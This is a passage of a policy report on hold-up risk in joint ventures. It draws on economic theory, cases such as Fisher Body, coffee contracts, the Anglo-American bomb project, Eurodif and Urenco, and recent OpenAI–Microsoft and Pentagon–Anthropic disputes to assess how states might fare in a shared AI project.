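A simple model in Lafontaine and Slade's survey illustrates the difference. Suppose a manufacturer and a supplier each choose an amount i to invest, at a cost of i²/2, and each unit invested adds 10 to the value of what they produce together. In a dispute, each unit a firm has invested is worth 6 to that firm if it owns the supplier's plant and 2 if it doesn't. If the firms split the gains from agreement equally, each invests the average of a unit's value in joint production and its value to the firm in a dispute. The plant's owner therefore invests 8 and the other firm invests 6, although both should ideally invest 10. The total value after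 costs is 90 whichever firm owns the plant.

Now suppose the supplier's investment becomes more productive, and each unit adds 14. The firms have more to lose from a dispute, so Williamson's theory predicts that the manufacturer is more likely to buy the supplier. But the total after costs is 132 if the supplier stays independent and only 128 if the manufacturer buys it, because the supplier would then invest 8 instead of 10. Grossman, Hart and Moore's theory therefore predicts that the manufacturer is less likely to buy the supplier.

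Lafontaine and Slade found very few direct tests of such predictions. They put this down partly to the theory's age and partly to its predictions changing with details that are hard to measure. Where the two theories disagree, the evidence on manufacturers and their suppliers mostly favours Williamson. One exception is a study of British manufacturing by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, which found more integration where the customer did a lot of research and less where the supplier did.

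Franchising also fits Hart and Moore's ownership theory quite well. In that theory, the person making the important investment should own the asset, and companies are indeed more likely to have an independent franchisee run a shop or restaurant when the franchisee's effort matters more. But other theories of incentives predict the same pattern, so Hart and Moore's advice on who should own a joint project's chips and model weights has less evidence behind it than Williamson's warning about specific investments.

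### Fisher Body and General Motors

The most famous example of hold-up is also the most disputed. In September 1919, General Motors (GM) bought 60% of Fisher Body, a maker of car bodies, and agreed to buy all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years. The price would be Fisher's costs plus 17.6%, capped at what other manufacturers paid for similar bodies. Price disputes would go to arbitration. In June 1926, with three years of the contract left, GM bought the rest of Fisher.

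Klein, Crawford and Alchian argued that GM bought Fisher Body to end a hold-up. The exclusive contract was supposed to protect Fisher, which had to invest heavily to supply GM. But demand for closed bodies then rose sharply, and GM couldn't buy them from anyone else. In Klein's early account, Fisher exploited this by using too much labour and refusing to build its plants next to GM's. Both practices raised costs, and every extra dollar of cost added 17.6 cents to Fisher's profit.

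Several researchers challenged this account in 2000. Ronald Coase, whose work in the 1930s founded the theory of the firm, pointed out that all the body plants Fisher built from 1922 to 1924 were next to GM assembly plants. In *The Fable of Fisher Body*, Ramon Casadesus-Masanell and Daniel Spulber argued that the two companies had trusted each other, and that GM bought Fisher to coordinate production, secure its supply of bodies and gain the Fisher brothers' executive talents.

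In *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, Freeland (2000) also concluded that GM had mainly wanted the Fisher brothers. By 1926 it feared that they were about to leave, and it had trouble financing new body plants. Freeland traced Klein's claims about labour and location to testimony that Alfred Sloan of GM gave about 30 years after the events. Documents from the time show no dispute over Fisher's production methods.

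The dates fit Freeland's explanation. *Contracting on Time* (2005) reports that the two elder brothers had seven-year employment contracts, with an option to quit after five. If the contracts began with the 1919 deal, they would have run out in 1926. Freeland also argued that the brothers held up GM, but only after they became its employees. GM then owned the factories but still depended on the brothers' knowledge.

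Klein later accepted that Fisher had built the new plants next to GM's, but argued that Fisher had used the threat of refusing to build them there to get better terms. The original contract didn't cover GM's 1922 request for smaller plants beside its own. Fisher resisted until GM agreed to pay half the additional investment, while the price formula stayed the same.

Suppose a new plant costs 176 and produces bodies at a cost of 100 a year, on which Fisher earns 17.6 a year. Fisher's return is 10% if it paid for the whole plant and 20% if GM paid for half. Production is the same either way, so this kind of hold-up wouldn't leave any plants in the wrong place.

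GM's 60% shareholding didn't prevent the change because its shares were in a five-year voting trust over which Fisher had a veto. After the trust ended, GM still had to respect the interests of the minority shareholders. Klein thought the dispute caused some waste in 1925 and 1926, when the two sides could not agree on a new plant in Flint and Fisher kept supplying Buick bodies from Detroit. He argued that GM then bought the remaining shares at a price that gave Fisher no continuing return for the hold-up.

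Klein's revised account is plausible but harder to test than the original. If hold-up can occur without visible waste, it can look much like an ordinary renegotiation in which GM paid for something it had not ordered in 1919. The case is therefore weak evidence that hold-up causes mergers. It is better evidence that a clause protecting one party can trap the other, since GM's promise to buy only from Fisher kept it from turning to another supplier when its needs changed. Members of an AI project that promised to use only the project's models would face the same risk.

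### Coffee mills that broke their contracts

Evidence of opportunism is clearer in the coffee trade, where courts and arbitrators typically don't enforce contracts. In *Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market*, Blouin and Macchiavello studied all 967 loans that one lender made to 272 coffee mills in 24 countries. Before the harvest, a mill signs a contract with a foreign buyer and borrows against it. The mill uses the loan to buy coffee from farmers and process it. When the coffee arrives, the buyer repays the lender directly. Once the mill has spent the loan, both the lender and the buyer depend on the mill to deliver the coffee.

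When a coffee mill defaults on a contract, it is hard to tell whether it couldn't deliver or chose not to. Blouin and Macchiavello solved this by comparing fixed-price contracts, which set the price at signing, with indexed contracts, whose price follows the world market. If the world price jumps, a mill with a fixed-price contract can gain by selling its coffee to someone else, but a mill with an indexed contract can't. They used the futures price on the day of signing as the expected price. When the world price rose 10% more than expected, defaults on fixed-price contracts rose by almost three percentage points, while defaults on indexed contracts didn't rise.

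Higher prices might also have forced mills to default by raising what they had to pay farmers. Blouin and Macchiavello therefore looked at deliveries due after the harvest, when the mills had already paid the farmers. Under fixed-price contracts, default was about 12 percentage points more likely for deliveries due in the week after a sudden price rise than in the week before. They estimated that 42% to 59% of defaults on fixed-price contracts were strategic, meaning that the mill could have delivered but chose not to.

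Most mills kept their promises. By the main measure, fewer than 10% of deliveries ended in default, and in another 12% the mill broke the agreement but still repaid the lender on time. Reputation probably helped, since Blouin and Macchiavello estimated that, for the median contract, a good relationship with the buyer and lender was worth 44% of the contract's value to the mill. The lender was less likely to lend again to a mill that had defaulted, especially if the default followed an unexpected price rise. But nearly all the defaulting mills were still in business years later.

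The study also supports the claim that fear of opportunism reduces production. By its estimates, the average mill would have produced 15.8% more if contracts had been perfectly enforceable. Mills that never defaulted suffered much of this loss. Buyers who didn't trust a mill signed indexed contracts with it, which removed the temptation to default but left the mill exposed to falling prices. About 39% of mills lacked insurance against price changes for this reason, and another 35% could not borrow as much as they could have used profitably.

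A mill defaults because its own alternatives have improved, which is not quite what B does to A after A dismantles its programme. B's alternatives improved in the same way in the earlier example, where it learned to make 59 alone. Future cooperation was then worth 9 to B, or 15% of its yearly share of 60, a much weaker restraint than the median mill's 44%.

Indexed prices would not help A either. They work for coffee because they pay the mill more whenever it could sell for more elsewhere. A similar contract for the joint project would give B a larger share whenever B became better able to manage alone, which is what A wants to prevent.

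### Hold-up in the laboratory

Experiments can separate hold-up from the other reasons that firms merge or break contracts. In a simple experiment, one player can spend 60 to create 100, and the other then proposes how to divide the 100. If the investor refuses, neither gets anything. A selfish investor would accept 1 rather than nothing, so a selfish partner would offer 1. The investor should expect this and keep the 60.

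Partners are usually more generous than this, and some investors trust them to be. But moderate generosity may not be enough. If the partner offers 50, which looks fair, the investor still loses 10. An offer of 80 would leave each of them 20 better off, but to offer that much, the partner has to take into account money the investor has already spent.

Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson found in *Promises, Threats and Fairness* (2004) that promises by the partner and threats by the investor both made hold-up less of a problem. Investors relied on their own threats as much as on their partners' promises, although the promises were more credible. Ellingsen and Johannesson explained this with a model in which people care about fairness and consistency. In the model, fair-minded people are more likely to keep a promise to share fairly but less likely to carry out a threat to punish someone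 who shares unfairly.

A sense of unfairness can also make a dispute more damaging. If A rejected B's new offer of 27.5 out of anger, A would get 5 and B would get 50, so each would lose 22.5. If B expects A to retaliate, as sellers did in the experiment by Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, it may ask for less.

The experiments therefore suggest that predictions that assume selfish bargainers overstate hold-up, at least between individuals. However, the outside-option principle, which makes the same assumption, also did well in the laboratory. It is unclear how far fairness would restrain governments. A leader's promise may not bind their successor, and voters may care more about their own country's share than about being fair to another country.

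### Trade between states

In *States Held Hostage*, Carnegie (2014) tested the theory on governments. If a country builds factories to supply a powerful neighbour, the neighbour can threaten to stop buying unless the country makes foreign policy concessions. Foreseeing this, the country may decide not to build the factories. Carnegie called this a political hold-up problem and argued that the World Trade Organization (WTO) can reduce it by helping to enforce trade agreements.

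If this is right, WTO membership should help most where two countries have the most to fear from each other. Carnegie built a formal model of the argument, tested its predictions statistically, and found that the WTO increased trade most between states that differed in power, type of government or alliances. It also increased trade in contract-intensive goods, which depend more on reliable agreements, and raised investment in fixed capital such as factories.

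Carnegie's study of the WTO is the evidence closest to an agreement between states, and it is mainly relevant to the claim that fear of hold-up reduces investment. The evidence is indirect, because Carnegie inferred the fear from increases in trade and investment after countries gained more protection. Joining the WTO also changes much else, including tariffs, and economists had already argued for years about whether it increases trade at all. But a general benefit of membership would not easily explain why dissimilar countries gained the most.

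Carnegie developed the argument in a book. In the chapter *WTO Membership as a Commitment Strategy* (2015), she argued that states try to extort concessions from weaker states whose interests differ from theirs, and that the weaker states protect themselves by trading and investing less efficiently. In her account, the WTO helps by giving members more to lose if they break their agreements.

Carnegie described a drawback of this protection in another chapter, *Reduced Effectiveness of Coercion* (2015). When an international institution makes coercion harder in one area, states turn to others. If the rules of a joint AI project protected A's share well, B might press A over defence or trade instead, and A might still give up something of equal value to keep its share.

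### Hold-up that leaves no trace

Observed cases probably understate the risk, because the parties most afraid of hold-up avoid exposure to it. Suppose half of all potential members face a 90% chance of hold-up and the other half face a 20% chance. With the payoffs in the running example, a party signs only if it thinks the chance of hold-up is below 80%, so only those facing the 20% chance would join. Hold-up would then occur in 20% of agreements, although the average risk for all potential members was 55%. The coffee data have a similar bias, because the mills that buyers trusted least had indexed contracts and so had no reason to default strategically.

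The stakes in these studies were also much smaller than those in a joint AI project. Laboratory players bargained over modest sums, and coffee mills risked their relationships with buyers and lenders. Larger stakes could make members draft their agreement more carefully, but they would also increase the reward for breaking it.

Most of the evidence on firms comes from countries with working courts. Those courts probably prevented some opportunism that would occur between states, so a low rate of hold-up among American firms would not be very reassuring. The coffee and WTO studies are more relevant in this respect. But coffee mills and trading states usually expect to need partners again, while a member of an AI project might expect its AI to make its partners unnecessary within a few years. None of these studies covers a party in that position.

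## States that pooled or gave up a strategic technology

Governments have faced choices like A's over nuclear weapons, uranium enrichment and satellite navigation. The closest case is Britain's 1943 decision to merge its atomic bomb project into the American one.

### Britain joins the American bomb project

Britain initially led the work on an atomic bomb. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two émigré physicists in Birmingham, worked out that a fairly small amount of uranium-235 would make a bomb. By September 1941 Winston Churchill had backed a full project, which made Britain the first state to decide to build one, according to the historian Andrew Brown in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. When President Roosevelt proposed a joint project, the British were unenthusiastic, partly because they thought their science was better. Churchill's adviser Lord Cherwell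 had also warned against leaving the work to the Americans. He was "very much averse" to putting himself completely at his neighbour's mercy, however much he trusted him.

By 1942 Britain had neither the steel nor the skilled workers for even a pilot plant to separate uranium. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, worried that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset". He offered closer cooperation in August 1942, but by then the US Army was running the American project and probably no longer thought it needed British help. Britain studied a wholly independent programme and concluded that such a programme could not affect the war in Europe (Fakley 1983, *The British Mission*). Britain's outside option was therefore already poor when it signed the Quebec Agreement in 1943.

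Under the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), neither Britain nor the United States could use the bomb against a third party without the other's consent, which gave Britain a veto over American use. The two countries agreed to exchange scientific research fully but left the sharing of information about large plants to ad hoc arrangements. Churchill gave up any post-war industrial advantage beyond what the American president considered fair. The agreement had no article on whether the exchange would continue after the war.

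Britain then gave up its wartime project at home. The Americans already expected to spend over $1 billion, while Britain spent about half a million pounds in 1943. James Chadwick, the senior British scientist, decided that his country's first duty was to help the Americans. About 35 British scientists went to Berkeley and 19 to the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, where they worked on most parts of the project but not on plutonium preparation.

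Roosevelt and Churchill tried to fill the gap in the agreement in September 1944. Meeting privately at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, they decided that full military and commercial collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries agreed to end it. Brown reports that Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about this decision. After he died, American officials had no authenticated text and had to ask the British for a photocopy.

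### How the United States changed the terms

In November 1945 President Truman, British prime minister Clement Attlee and the Canadian prime minister signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". By April 1946 the joint committee was deadlocked over what this meant. Truman recalled in a newspaper account, Papers Past's *Control of Atomic Weapons*, that Attlee took it to mean at least a full exchange of information and a fair division of uranium. Attlee also argued that Britain had voluntarily stopped its own work during the war and deserved help restarting it. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science and that he had never agreed to help Britain build a plutonium reactor, according to the State Department adviser Gordon Arneson in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*.

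In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, also known as the McMahon Act, which allowed the death penalty for passing on restricted nuclear data, civilian or military. Many members of Congress were worried about spies, especially after news of a Soviet network in Canada. They were hardly trying to extract better terms from Britain, since the Quebec Agreement was still secret, but Britain lost its access anyway. In June 1947 Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, told the American ambassador that people in London felt the United States had not kept its promises. The ambassador answered that American law bound his government, as Douglas (1947) reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*.

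What followed looks much more like hold-up. Since July 1946 the two countries had divided new uranium ore equally. Britain had no large plants yet, so it built up a stockpile of about 3,200 tons while the American bomb programme ran short. The American government wanted the ore and an end to Britain's veto. Britain needed American aid under the Marshall Plan. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, an influential Republican, said he would feel obliged to propose conditions on that aid if the talks failed, according to a note attached to Defense Secretary Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

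The modus vivendi of January 1948 ended the Quebec Agreement and with it the British veto. The British negotiators arrived with orders not to ship any of the ore stockpile, but after returning home to consult midway through the talks, they were ready to give up most of it. The United States got all the ore from the Belgian Congo, the main source, for two years. Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed. Under Secretary of State Robert Lovett told Congress that this exchange seemed "heavily loaded in our favor" (*Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, 1948). Arneson acknowledged that the Americans shared less than the British had hoped.

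Attlee tried to recover some influence over the bomb in December 1950, during the Korean War. Truman told him that he would not consider using it without consulting Britain, but refused to put this in writing, according to Ambassador Jessup's *Memorandum for the Record* (1950). American officials then persuaded the British to delete the promise from the minutes the two sides exchanged.

### What uranium and knowledge were worth

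Britain had limited leverage from withholding uranium, even though the Americans needed a steady supply and could not quickly replace it. Britain relied on American protection, so it would also have suffered from withholding the ore. Lovett's team told the British that no Western country would be safe if American bomb production slowed down.

In the running example, if A could withhold an input and lower B's disagreement payoff from 50 to 40, a renegotiation would give A 32.5 instead of 27.5. But if withholding it also lowered A's own disagreement payoff by 10, because A depended on B for its defence, A would still get only 27.5. If B threatened to cut off aid, A's share could fall further.

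The ore was also going to lose its value. Lovett expected new techniques to reduce American dependence on imports, and under the modus vivendi Britain helped to look for more uranium. So it was reasonable for Britain to trade its claim while the ore was scarce. But it was arguably a mistake to accept a promise of future information in return, because the Americans could decide later how much to share.

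Britain's knowledge gave it less bargaining power than the uranium did, because the Americans already had most of that knowledge. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, called the British contribution substantial but said the United States could have managed without it. The knowledge was more useful at home, where no law could take away what the scientists had learned. Fakley believed that Britain's later programme would have been very different without it.

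In January 1947 a small group of ministers secretly decided that Britain should build its own atomic bomb. Bevin argued that the country could not accept an American monopoly. Britain tested a bomb in October 1952, but the United States tested a far more powerful thermonuclear device the following month. Britain tested its own thermonuclear design in November 1957.

Britain and the United States resumed full cooperation in 1958, almost 12 years after the McMahon Act. By then their weapons research had followed remarkably similar paths, according to Fakley, so each had something to offer. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, had also alarmed the United States in October 1957, and Brown describes how Prime Minister Harold Macmillan used that alarm to press for a new agreement. It is hard to tell how much Britain's own bombs contributed to the renewed cooperation and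 how much Sputnik did.

Britain was probably still right to join the Manhattan Project in 1943. It could not have built a bomb during the war, and its scientists came home knowing much more than when they left.

### Iran's share of a French enrichment plant

Iran contributed money rather than an existing programme. In 1974 the Shah lent France's atomic energy commission $1 billion to build a plant for Eurodif, a multinational company that would enrich uranium for power stations. The loan entitled Iran to buy 10% of the output, and in 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future services, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*. Iran also owned 40% of a company that held 25% of Eurodif, an indirect stake of 10%, according to Barzashka's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*. But the plant stood in France and operated under French law, and only France had access to the technology.

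The Eurodif plant opened in 1979, the year of Iran's revolution. The new government had little interest in nuclear power, so it cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. Iran wanted its loan back, and the French side wanted compensation. *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* (2021) dealt with an attempt to freeze France's loan repayments. France repaid $330 million under an agreement to go to arbitration, according to MEES's *Majlis Approves Arbitration for Eurodif Dispute* (1987). In a final settlement in 1991, Iran received a total of $1.6 billion for the loan and interest.

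By then Iran wanted the uranium again, but France argued that the contract had expired in 1990 and refused to deliver any. Iran kept its shares, but under the 1991 settlement they gave it no right to technology or enriched uranium, as the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) explained. By 2007 France was also blocking Iran's dividends under United Nations sanctions. In a complaint circulated by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, Iran said France was still holding 50 tonnes of Iran's natural uranium from a separate contract, despite a court ruling in Lausanne.

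Iran's case illustrates the difference between owning shares in an asset and controlling it. Iran got its money back with interest but never received any enriched uranium from the plant it had helped pay for. The case is a poor example of hold-up, though, because Iran was the first to withdraw.

The dispute has also made later agreements harder. When Russia proposed enriching uranium for Iran on Russian soil in the 2000s, Iran could cite Eurodif as a reason to enrich at home. In October Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the country would neither stop enriching nor hand over its stockpile (Cyprus News Agency, *Η Τεχεράνη δεν θα εγκαταλείψει τον εμπλουτισμό ουρανίου λέει αξιωματούχος*, 2026).

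### Britain and Galileo

Britain helped pay for Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, and did not build one of its own. British companies supplied the satellites' navigation equipment and worked on an encrypted signal for armed forces and emergency services. As a member state, Britain could use this signal and help design its security.

A 2011 EU decision required countries outside the Union to reach special agreements before using the secure signal, and barred them from making its most sensitive components. After Britain voted to leave the EU, the European Commission applied these rules to it. In 2018 British companies lost the chance to bid for secure work, and the Commission moved a back-up security centre from Britain to Spain. Britain asked to stay involved in the design so that its armed forces would not have to rely on a system it could not check, but the Commission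 refused. Britain gave up on the secure signal at the end of 2018. It considered building its own system, at an estimated cost of £3–5 billion, but dropped the idea in 2020.

The EU shut Britain out without having to reopen any terms. Britain had accepted the rule when it expected to remain a member, and it changed its own status by leaving. It could cope with the loss because it still had the American GPS system, including the encrypted military signal. A country that left a joint AI project might have no such substitute if the members had agreed to ban training anywhere else.

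### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it left about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads in Ukraine, along with several thousand smaller tactical ones. The tactical warheads had gone to Russia by May 1992. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to send the strategic warheads to Russia for dismantling. In return, Ukraine would get fuel for its nuclear power stations and American help with the costs.

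Ukraine also wanted promises about its security. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its independence and borders and not to use force against it, but they did not promise to defend it. The last nuclear warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014. That year President Vladimir Putin suggested that if Ukraine had had a revolution, it was a new state with which Russia had signed no agreements. Russia launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

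Whether Ukraine ever had usable nuclear weapons is disputed. Moscow held the launch codes, and Ukraine had no factory for making or properly maintaining warheads. But Ukraine had physical custody of the weapons, a large missile industry and skilled engineers, who might in time have bypassed the locks or built new weapons from the nuclear material. While they worked, Ukraine would have risked sanctions or even a Russian attack.

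Ukraine's outside option was weaker than one would expect from its number of warheads, but strong enough to win something in return. The exchange of warheads for fuel was the part of the deal that worked best, because both sides could deliver within a few years. The promise about borders had to hold indefinitely, long after Ukraine had handed over the warheads. No one can know whether keeping them would have prevented the war.

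### Why Urenco has lasted

Urenco enriches uranium, as Eurodif did, but its founders divided control differently. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo in 1970 and combined their research on centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines used for enrichment. All three governments have access to the technology, each has a veto on the committee that supervises the venture, and each came to host a plant.

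The partners in Urenco have had serious disagreements. In the late 1970s Dutch politicians delayed a contract with Brazil because they wanted stricter controls on the plutonium its reactors would produce. Britain has since left the EU, and Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023. Urenco still operates in all three countries.

According to Arms Control Today, Urenco's arrangement avoided the unequal status of Eurodif's partners, and this probably helped keep it stable. If one partner had tried to exclude the others, they would still have had plants and known how to run them. In the running example, this is like A and B each keeping most of what they could make alone. Intelsat's members had similar but weaker protection because they physically controlled their earth stations.

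Urenco had other advantages. The partners were allies, and other companies sold enriched uranium, so none could expect to gain a decisive lead by breaking away. Operators can add centrifuges gradually, in groups, so the partners could spread production over three sites without losing much efficiency. An AI project might lose more by dividing its computers, at least for its largest training runs. One successful venture is not enough to establish which of these features mattered most.

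Sharing the technology also made it easier to steal. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan and used them in its nuclear weapons programme. Urenco guards the technology more closely at its plant in the United States, where Americans have no access to it, as the Washington Institute points out. This also gives Urenco some protection against the US government, which would struggle to repair or replace the centrifuges if it seized the plant.

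### How far the comparison with AI goes

These cases cannot show how often hold-up happens, because most are well known for having gone wrong, while many joint ventures that worked have attracted less attention. Only in the British case did one partner clearly try to get better terms from another that had become dependent, and even there the original breach came from a law that Congress passed for other reasons. A revolution, a referendum and a war explain much of what went wrong in the other cases. For a government deciding whether to join an AI project, however, the cause of a breach may matter less than what the government could do afterwards.

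An AI model is much easier to copy than a nuclear bomb. Britain's scientists took their knowledge home, but the country still had to build reactors and factories to use that knowledge. A member that left an AI project with the model weights would need only enough chips to run them. Easy copying also helps the host, because a member cannot take back weights that the host has already copied, whereas Britain could refuse to ship its uranium.

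AI also changes much faster than nuclear weapons did. Britain tested its first bomb seven years after the United States, and the bomb was still a useful deterrent. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a state using AI methods seven years out of date would need about 2,200 times as much compute to get the same results. A state that gave up its AI capability could not count on having 12 years to rebuild its position, as Britain did before 1958.

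Nuclear programmes were secret, but their materials were easier to track than improvements to an AI model would be. American officials knew roughly how much uranium Britain had, and a nuclear test is hard to hide. A host could improve a model inside a data centre without its partners noticing, so they might not know how much their bargaining position had weakened until the host asked for new terms. Secrecy about the agreement itself would be easier to avoid. Britain relied on private promises from an American president who did not tell his own officials about them, and Congress did not know what he had promised when it later cut off Britain's access.

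## Recent disputes over AI and computing supply

Parties that depend on each other often quarrel without any hold-up taking place. Hold-up requires four conditions. One party has made a commitment that is expensive to undo and worth much less with anyone else. The agreement leaves the disputed matter open. The party's alternatives have become worse since it committed. The other party then demands new terms. Of five recent disputes, only the one between OpenAI and Microsoft clearly meets all four:

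| Dispute | Costly commitment | Terms left open | Worse alternatives | Demand for new terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026 | Small | Yes | No | Yes |
| US chip controls on China, since 2022 | Yes | No agreement | Partly | No |
| The US government and Nvidia, 2025 | Yes | No agreement | Yes | Yes |
| The United States and Ukraine, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, partly denied |

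### OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI in three deals between 2019 and 2023 and built supercomputers for it. In return, Microsoft received an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology and a share of its profits, as Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May in Elon Musk's lawsuit against both companies (Piedmont Exedra, 2026).

Nadella called the investment a "one-way door", according to GeekWire. Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, so OpenAI got computing power that Microsoft's own AI teams could have used. The contract also barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI and capped the size of the models it could train (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*). The cap worked much like the training thresholds in the two draft treaties. Of these parties, Microsoft came closest to giving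 up frontier capability by agreement, but it gave up only the option of building AGI. It kept its data centres and went on training smaller models.

OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing, and its weak position became clear in November 2023, when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, and hundreds said they would accept. The board reinstated Altman five days after dismissing him. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted for the dismissal, testified that he changed his mind because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

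OpenAI had leverage too, because the 2019 contract let it cut off Microsoft's access to its technology if OpenAI's board decided that the company had achieved AGI. OpenAI defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which left much room for argument. In 2023 the companies added a financial test. Microsoft's exclusive rights would end once the board determined that OpenAI's AI could earn the maximum profits due to investors, about $100 billion in total. The AI did not need to have earned the money yet, but Microsoft had to approve the method of calculation, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*.

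Microsoft also found that its licence did not guarantee OpenAI's full cooperation. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI shared information selectively, so Microsoft's teams struggled to understand techniques such as chain-of-thought reasoning. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's consumer AI business, complained that OpenAI was not meeting its obligations. A member of a joint AI project could have the same trouble if the treaty promised access to research but did not say how much help the researchers had to give.

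### The 2025 renegotiation

In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its for-profit business, and Microsoft withheld it. Microsoft wanted to remove the AGI clause and keep its access to OpenAI's technology after their contract expired in 2030. OpenAI wanted to reduce the 20% of revenue it paid Microsoft.

Delay threatened OpenAI more than Microsoft. A $20 billion commitment from the investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the restructuring by year-end, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Talks Deeper Tech Collaboration as OpenAI Eyes Google, Oracle Backing*. Techzine reported that Microsoft was prepared to abandon the talks and rely on its existing contract. That contract gave Microsoft an inside option, since it could keep using OpenAI's models during the dispute. By Nash's formula, each dollar that OpenAI stood to lose if the talks failed gave Microsoft about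 50 cents more in a settlement.

OpenAI also looked for a way to threaten Microsoft. Its executives discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour and asking federal regulators to review the contract, according to Reuters' *OpenAI executives have discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior, WSJ reports* (2025).

The companies reached a deal in October 2025 and amended it in April 2026. The table shows how the main terms changed, based on announcements by Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI (2025) and on the amended terms that Microsoft published in April.

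| Term | Early 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New computing for OpenAI | Microsoft had a right of first refusal | No such right, but OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services | Microsoft remains the main cloud partner |
| Sale of OpenAI's models to developers | Only on Microsoft's cloud | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI | On any cloud |
| Microsoft's licence | Until 2030, or AGI if sooner | Until 2032, including models built after AGI | Until 2032, but no longer exclusive |
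| Who decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | AGI no longer affects payments |
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue | A share until the panel confirms AGI | A share until 2030, up to a total cap |

According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft appeared to have extracted significant concessions in October. It received a stake of about 27% in OpenAI, worth $135 billion, and the deal removed the limits on its returns. But OpenAI got its restructuring and more freedom to buy computing elsewhere. All four conditions for hold-up applied to both companies. Since each had something the other needed, the result looks more like a trade than A's one-sided loss in the running example.

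### Why the terms moved again in 2026

In February OpenAI agreed to offer Frontier, its platform for building AI agents, through Amazon's cloud, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft believed that this breached its exclusive rights. According to TechSpot, the dispute centred on whether OpenAI could offer a system called the Stateful Runtime Environment through Amazon without breaking its contract with Microsoft. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times that the company would sue over a breach, but Directions on Microsoft (2026) noted that Microsoft took no legal action.

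In April Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence and stopped sharing its own revenue with OpenAI. It also secured payments from OpenAI until 2030, regardless of OpenAI's progress. GeekWire cited a report that these payments were capped at $38 billion. If OpenAI still pays 20% of its revenue, it will reach the cap after taking in $190 billion.

The shift fits the bargaining model quite well. OpenAI had been short of alternatives in 2025, and Amazon gave it one. Microsoft's alternatives were also improving because it could now build its own frontier models. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) described the first results in June. But around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue still depended on OpenAI in August, according to *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026). A single negotiation had given Microsoft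 the right to compete, but Suleyman expected it to take several years to do so fully.

The Decoder reported that the AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft was meant to keep a single profit-driven company from controlling a world-changing technology. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traced the clause from a broad definition in 2019 through the profit test and the expert panel to its removal. The public, whom the clause protected, had no vote on it, and the companies traded it away once Microsoft wanted it gone and OpenAI wanted other things more. Members of a joint project could do the same with a limit on the AI's goals if the people it protects have no say in amendments.

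### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two later disagreed over military use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This restricted the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their work for the Pentagon.

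Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found the designation under one law unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

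In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he had not provided the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The full court had overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear this one.

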